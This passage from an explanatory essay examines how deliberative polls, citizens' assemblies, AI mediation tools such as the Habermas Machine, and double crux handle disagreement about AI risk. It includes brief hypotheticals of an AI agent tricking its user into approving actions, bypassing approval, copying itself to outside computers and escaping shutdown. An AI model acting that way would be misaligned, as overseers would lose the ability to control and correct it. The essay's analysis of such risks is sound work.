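The comparison is also flawed because about 74% of the control group completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part. Those who spent a weekend discussing chatbots may have been more open to changing their minds about them than those who only had to complete a survey.

The organisers told participants which kind of AI they meant, and about 60% of participants had already used it. Ruth and Omar could have joined the same group without talking past each other, but they would have learned nothing about whether Ruth's agent will be built.

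### Which AI the organisers meant

More recent polls have also covered specific technologies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, for example about housing or jobs. The poll's material explained that the law wasn't about generative AI. The lab's *AI Wearables* reports two polls with Meta, of 300 Americans and 250 Indians, about wearable devices.

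Of these polls, the one in November 2025 came closest to Ruth's concerns. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* defines as advanced systems that reason, plan and act on behalf of users. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial tasks. They were more open to using agents for those tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring a person's final approval.

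That safeguard depends on an assumption about the agent's capabilities. An approval button protects people from an agent that waits for approval, but not from one that could trick its user into pressing the button or carry out the action some other way. The briefing, which academics and civil society groups had vetted for balance and accuracy, may well have been fair to every view about the agents that companies were then selling. But a briefing can present both sides of every question and still rest on one assumption about what kind of AI is being discussed.

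Citizens' assemblies work similarly but usually run longer and end with recommendations. *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that a jury of 24 people, which met between September and December 2024, called for strong regulation of AI in Irish healthcare. The organisers had specified a use for AI but not a particular system.

The Swiss university EPFL held a citizens' assembly on AI in general. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them. They heard from experts and politicians, voted on which issues mattered most, and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for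 human-made work, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the 20 proposals deals directly with that danger. The preamble comes closest, calling AI a "good servant, bad master" and asking for limits on how far it can make decisions by itself. Participants may have decided loss of control was less urgent than jobs and copyright once they had learned more, or they may have spent the four days thinking about the tools that most of them already used. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell, since the organisers didn't ask participants which systems they had in mind.

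Participants rated the organisers' neutrality highly. But the main introduction to AI came from a professor at the centre that organised the assembly, and people new to a subject can't easily judge what a speaker has left out.

| Event | Participants | AI under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots |
| Irish health jury, late 2024 | 24 | Any AI used in healthcare |
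| Colorado law poll, October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Algorithms that make predictions and decisions |
| Agents forum, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Agents that plan and act for users |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | AI in general |

Future assemblies could do better. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Irish politician welcomed a parliamentary committee's recommendation for a national assembly on how the country should deal with AI. That question is nearly as broad as the Munk motion, so the assembly's organisers will have to decide which systems to describe. They could start with a suggestion from participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), who wanted to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating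 much of research and development or working independently for long periods.

Definitions help experts too, but only up to a point. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The repeated rounds are partly meant to remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could still imagine different routes to the same disaster. The experts gave the highest average chance of catastrophe by late 2030, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes AI that persuades people, designs weapons or spreads copies of itself. One expert could have been thinking of an AI that helps a terrorist and another of Ruth's agent.

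### A Harvard audience before and after

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured whether discussion changes people's estimates of existential risk, which none of the events above did. It studied a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13.

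About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The people who changed their answers were mostly those who had known least about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
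|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The experts' result depends on two people who lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares wonder whether experts were better able to appreciate one of Kestin's questions, about whether LLMs might be easier to align because they learn from human data. That question depends on the same capability assumption as Byrnes's argument with the optimists, but two people are far too few to show that the question changed anyone's mind.

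There are also good reasons to be careful with the overall result. Soares, whose book argues that the danger is very high, co-wrote the study. The study had no control group, people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to sound more worried afterwards. Kestin raised objections, but the audience heard no second expert who believed them. As a form of deliberation, the event was closer to the Munk Debate than to the chatbot forum.

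Another problem is that the question, like the researchers' survey it came from, described no system, whereas Soares talked about superintelligence. A newcomer might have arrived thinking of better chatbots and left thinking of superintelligence. Suppose she had always put the risk at 10% for better chatbots and 70% for superintelligence. If she thought the two equally likely before the talk, she would have answered 40%. If she then decided that superintelligence was three times as likely as better chatbots, she would have answered 55%, although she hadn't changed her mind about how dangerous either system was. Asking about each system separately would have shown whether this happened.

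The newcomers at Harvard changed their views more than people who already knew the arguments, and the committed opponents who spent eight weeks looking for cruxes barely changed theirs. So results from a citizens' assembly can't show what would happen if Yampolskiy and LeCun took part in one. Newcomers have less to unlearn and no reputation to protect, and they can discover an argument that a specialist rejected years ago.

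### More agreement, or more accuracy?

People also moved in different directions at different events. The Harvard audience became more worried about AI, while the Swiss participants became more favourable towards it. In the chatbot forum, the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54%. These groups discussed different things, so their changes don't contradict each other. But unless all of them happened to move towards the truth, a change of opinion after a discussion isn't in itself a sign of accuracy.

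Defenders of Fishkin's deliberative polls argue that the process is fair because participants hear facts and reasons they would otherwise have missed and then decide for themselves. Hewitt and colleagues use this standard to judge the influence of LLMs. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six LLMs about policy or, in a control group, about travel. They then compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls that had covered the same 65 proposals. Conversations about policy tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

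The conversations with LLMs didn't bring the political parties closer together, though. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points on the same proposals. With the LLMs it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hearing from people on the other side may narrow the gap in a way that talking to a chatbot doesn't, but the chats may also have been too short, at ten minutes on average. Hewitt and colleagues add that deliberation reduces polarisation on complex policies more than on symbolic issues tied to people's identities. AI risk may become one of those symbolic issues if people start to identify as "doomers" or "accelerationists".

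An estimate of extinction risk is a claim about the world, so it needs to be accurate, whereas a policy vote can be legitimate without being correct. The organisers of an assembly could test accuracy by asking participants and a control group to forecast AI results due within a year, both before and after the discussions. If the participants improved more, that would be evidence that discussion helps people judge AI's progress. However, the 2022 tournament showed that good short-term forecasters still disagree about the long-term danger.

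### A machine that drafts agreements

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which an AI acted as the mediator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how their system worked. It was called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding.

People in groups of up to five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system ran an election with the predicted rankings. The group saw the winning drafts, ranked them and criticised the favourite. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants, who never spoke to each other, voted again.

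*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, as they chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Groups that used the machine also became less divided, while groups that discussed the questions without a mediator did not. The team replicated the main findings with a sample that matched the British population.

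Most later criticism has been about the machine's purpose. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation involves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas didn't think that discussion should be designed to end in consensus. Tessler and colleagues also warn that larger groups might get short, bland statements with little content. The machine did not assess whether the opinions it combined were well informed.

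### When everyone agrees on the wording

Bland statements are a particular risk in arguments about AI, because vague wording can win votes from people who have different systems in mind. Imagine a group of five, in which two people think like Ruth, two think like Omar, and the fifth is undecided. The machine drafts three statements:

- *Strict:* Nobody should build an agent that people might be unable to shut down.
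- *Relaxed:* AI is a tool, and ordinary product rules are enough.
- *Vague:* Advanced AI should always remain under human control.

Those who think like Ruth rank the strict statement first, the vague one second and the relaxed one last. Those who think like Omar rank them in the reverse order. The fifth person prefers the vague statement, so it beats each of the others by three votes to two. It also wins under the Schulze method, the kind of ranked voting that Tessler and colleagues give as an example, because that method always elects an option that beats every other head to head.

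All five might then happily sign the statement. Omar would take "advanced AI" to mean next year's chatbot and think the statement required nothing new. Ruth would take the term to mean her agent and think the statement ruled out building one until researchers knew how to control it. They would discover the difference when somebody tried to turn the statement into a law.

The machine's second round gives them a chance to discover it sooner. If Ruth asked in her criticism which systems the statement covered, the revised version might specify them. But she would have to notice the problem first, and a version that avoided it would still do better in the vote. A simple addition would be to ask everyone, once they agree on a text, whether it applies to an office chatbot, to an agent with access to a company's servers and to a system more capable than its supervisors. If their answers differ, they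 have agreed on the wording but not on which systems it covers.

People can sensibly agree that reducing AI risk should be a priority while disagreeing about how large the risk is. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the people who completed both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the wording that scientists had signed in May 2023. Yet 43% of them put the risk below 40%, and the rest put it higher. Nobody can therefore tell from a signature what the signatory expects to happen, or from which AI.

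AI may be more useful before a discussion than at the end of it. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, divided 1,173 Americans into 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them, some reflected alone, and some did neither. The groups that had used the chatbot scored higher on a standard measure of discussion quality, giving fuller reasons and showing more respect for counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that hadn't reflected and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone, and the improvement was largest in groups that disagreed. The experiment didn't test whether participants' opinions became more accurate. Before a discussion of AI risk, a similar chatbot could easily ask participants to describe the AI they have in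 mind, since others may be imagining a different one.

Researchers can't entirely replace human participants with LLMs. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups reported more agreement than the human groups they were supposed to reproduce.

### Double crux

Double crux is a discussion method for two people that needs no briefing or software. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, developed it. A double crux is a question on which both people's views depend. One answer would move the first person towards the second's view, and the other would move the second towards the first's.

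Suppose Ruth and Omar try a structured discussion. They begin by replacing "AI is dangerous" with a specific claim, such as "by 2040, somebody will run an AI that its operators can't shut down". Each then lists the beliefs that support their view. Ruth believes, among other things, that an agent could copy itself to computers outside its company's control. Omar's list includes the belief that a company can always switch off the machines its AI runs on. Both beliefs depend largely on whether agents can copy themselves elsewhere. If they can't, Ruth will worry much less, and if they can, Omar will worry more. So they stop arguing about whether AI is dangerous and look for ways to test whether agents can copy themselves. If they then disagree about what a test shows, they repeat the process with that disagreement.

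Double crux should be good at exposing capability assumptions, since it's hard to say what would change your mind about a system without describing the system. But the evidence that it works is weak. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels his account "Preliminary/tentative". In an earlier essay, also called *Double Crux*, he says that even clumsy attempts seem to increase understanding and reduce conflict, but that is an instructor's impression of his own technique. Some people who took CFAR's courses came away confused and without a method they could use.

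*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observes that the method had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, perhaps because it is difficult to teach in writing. It is also awkward to practise, since people who tried it at meetups often had trouble finding anything to disagree about. Disagreements about AI risk are easy to find, but some contain no double crux. The speed at which AI could improve itself is a crux for the argument in *AI 2027* but much less of one for Kapoor and Narayanan. In such a case, the two sides would have to discuss each side's cruxes in turn.

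The Forecasting Research Institute's project was the closest thing to a large trial of structured discussion. Participants mostly kept their opinions, but by the end they could describe each other's arguments. This may be enough for people who only want to know what they are arguing about.

### RAND's shared goals

The research organisation RAND has proposed starting debates about AGI strategy from what people want instead of what they expect. In March 2026, Predd, Baker and colleagues argued in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is an international security system stable enough for them to build that way of living. The two depend on each other, and the hope is that opponents who accept both will move from polarised argument to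 designing concrete strategies.

Yuan's (2026) summary for Chinese readers, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, highlights the proposal's emphasis on keeping options open. The United States and China disagree about many things, but neither wants to lose the ability to determine its own future. A shared interest like this could make cooperation possible between governments that will never agree on a forecast.

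Ruth and Omar could both accept RAND's two goals today. But "meaningful control" can be read in the same two ways as "under human control" in the group of five. Omar might think people keep meaningful control if they can choose which AI products to use, while Ruth might think they lose it once anyone builds her agent. They would then agree on the goal but recommend opposite policies until they discussed which systems could take that control away.

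The proposal is also for people who are preparing for transformative AI. Yuan describes a debate between those who want rapid progress and those who see AI as an existential threat. This leaves out Salvaggio, who thinks belief in AGI is itself part of the problem. He could reasonably refuse to join a discussion of AGI strategy that starts by assuming AGI is worth planning for. RAND's goals could still work for him if the organisers asked which strategies would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. For instance, the *AI 2027* team and Kapoor and Narayanan both supported independent audits, though they disagree about nearly everything that happens after 2030.
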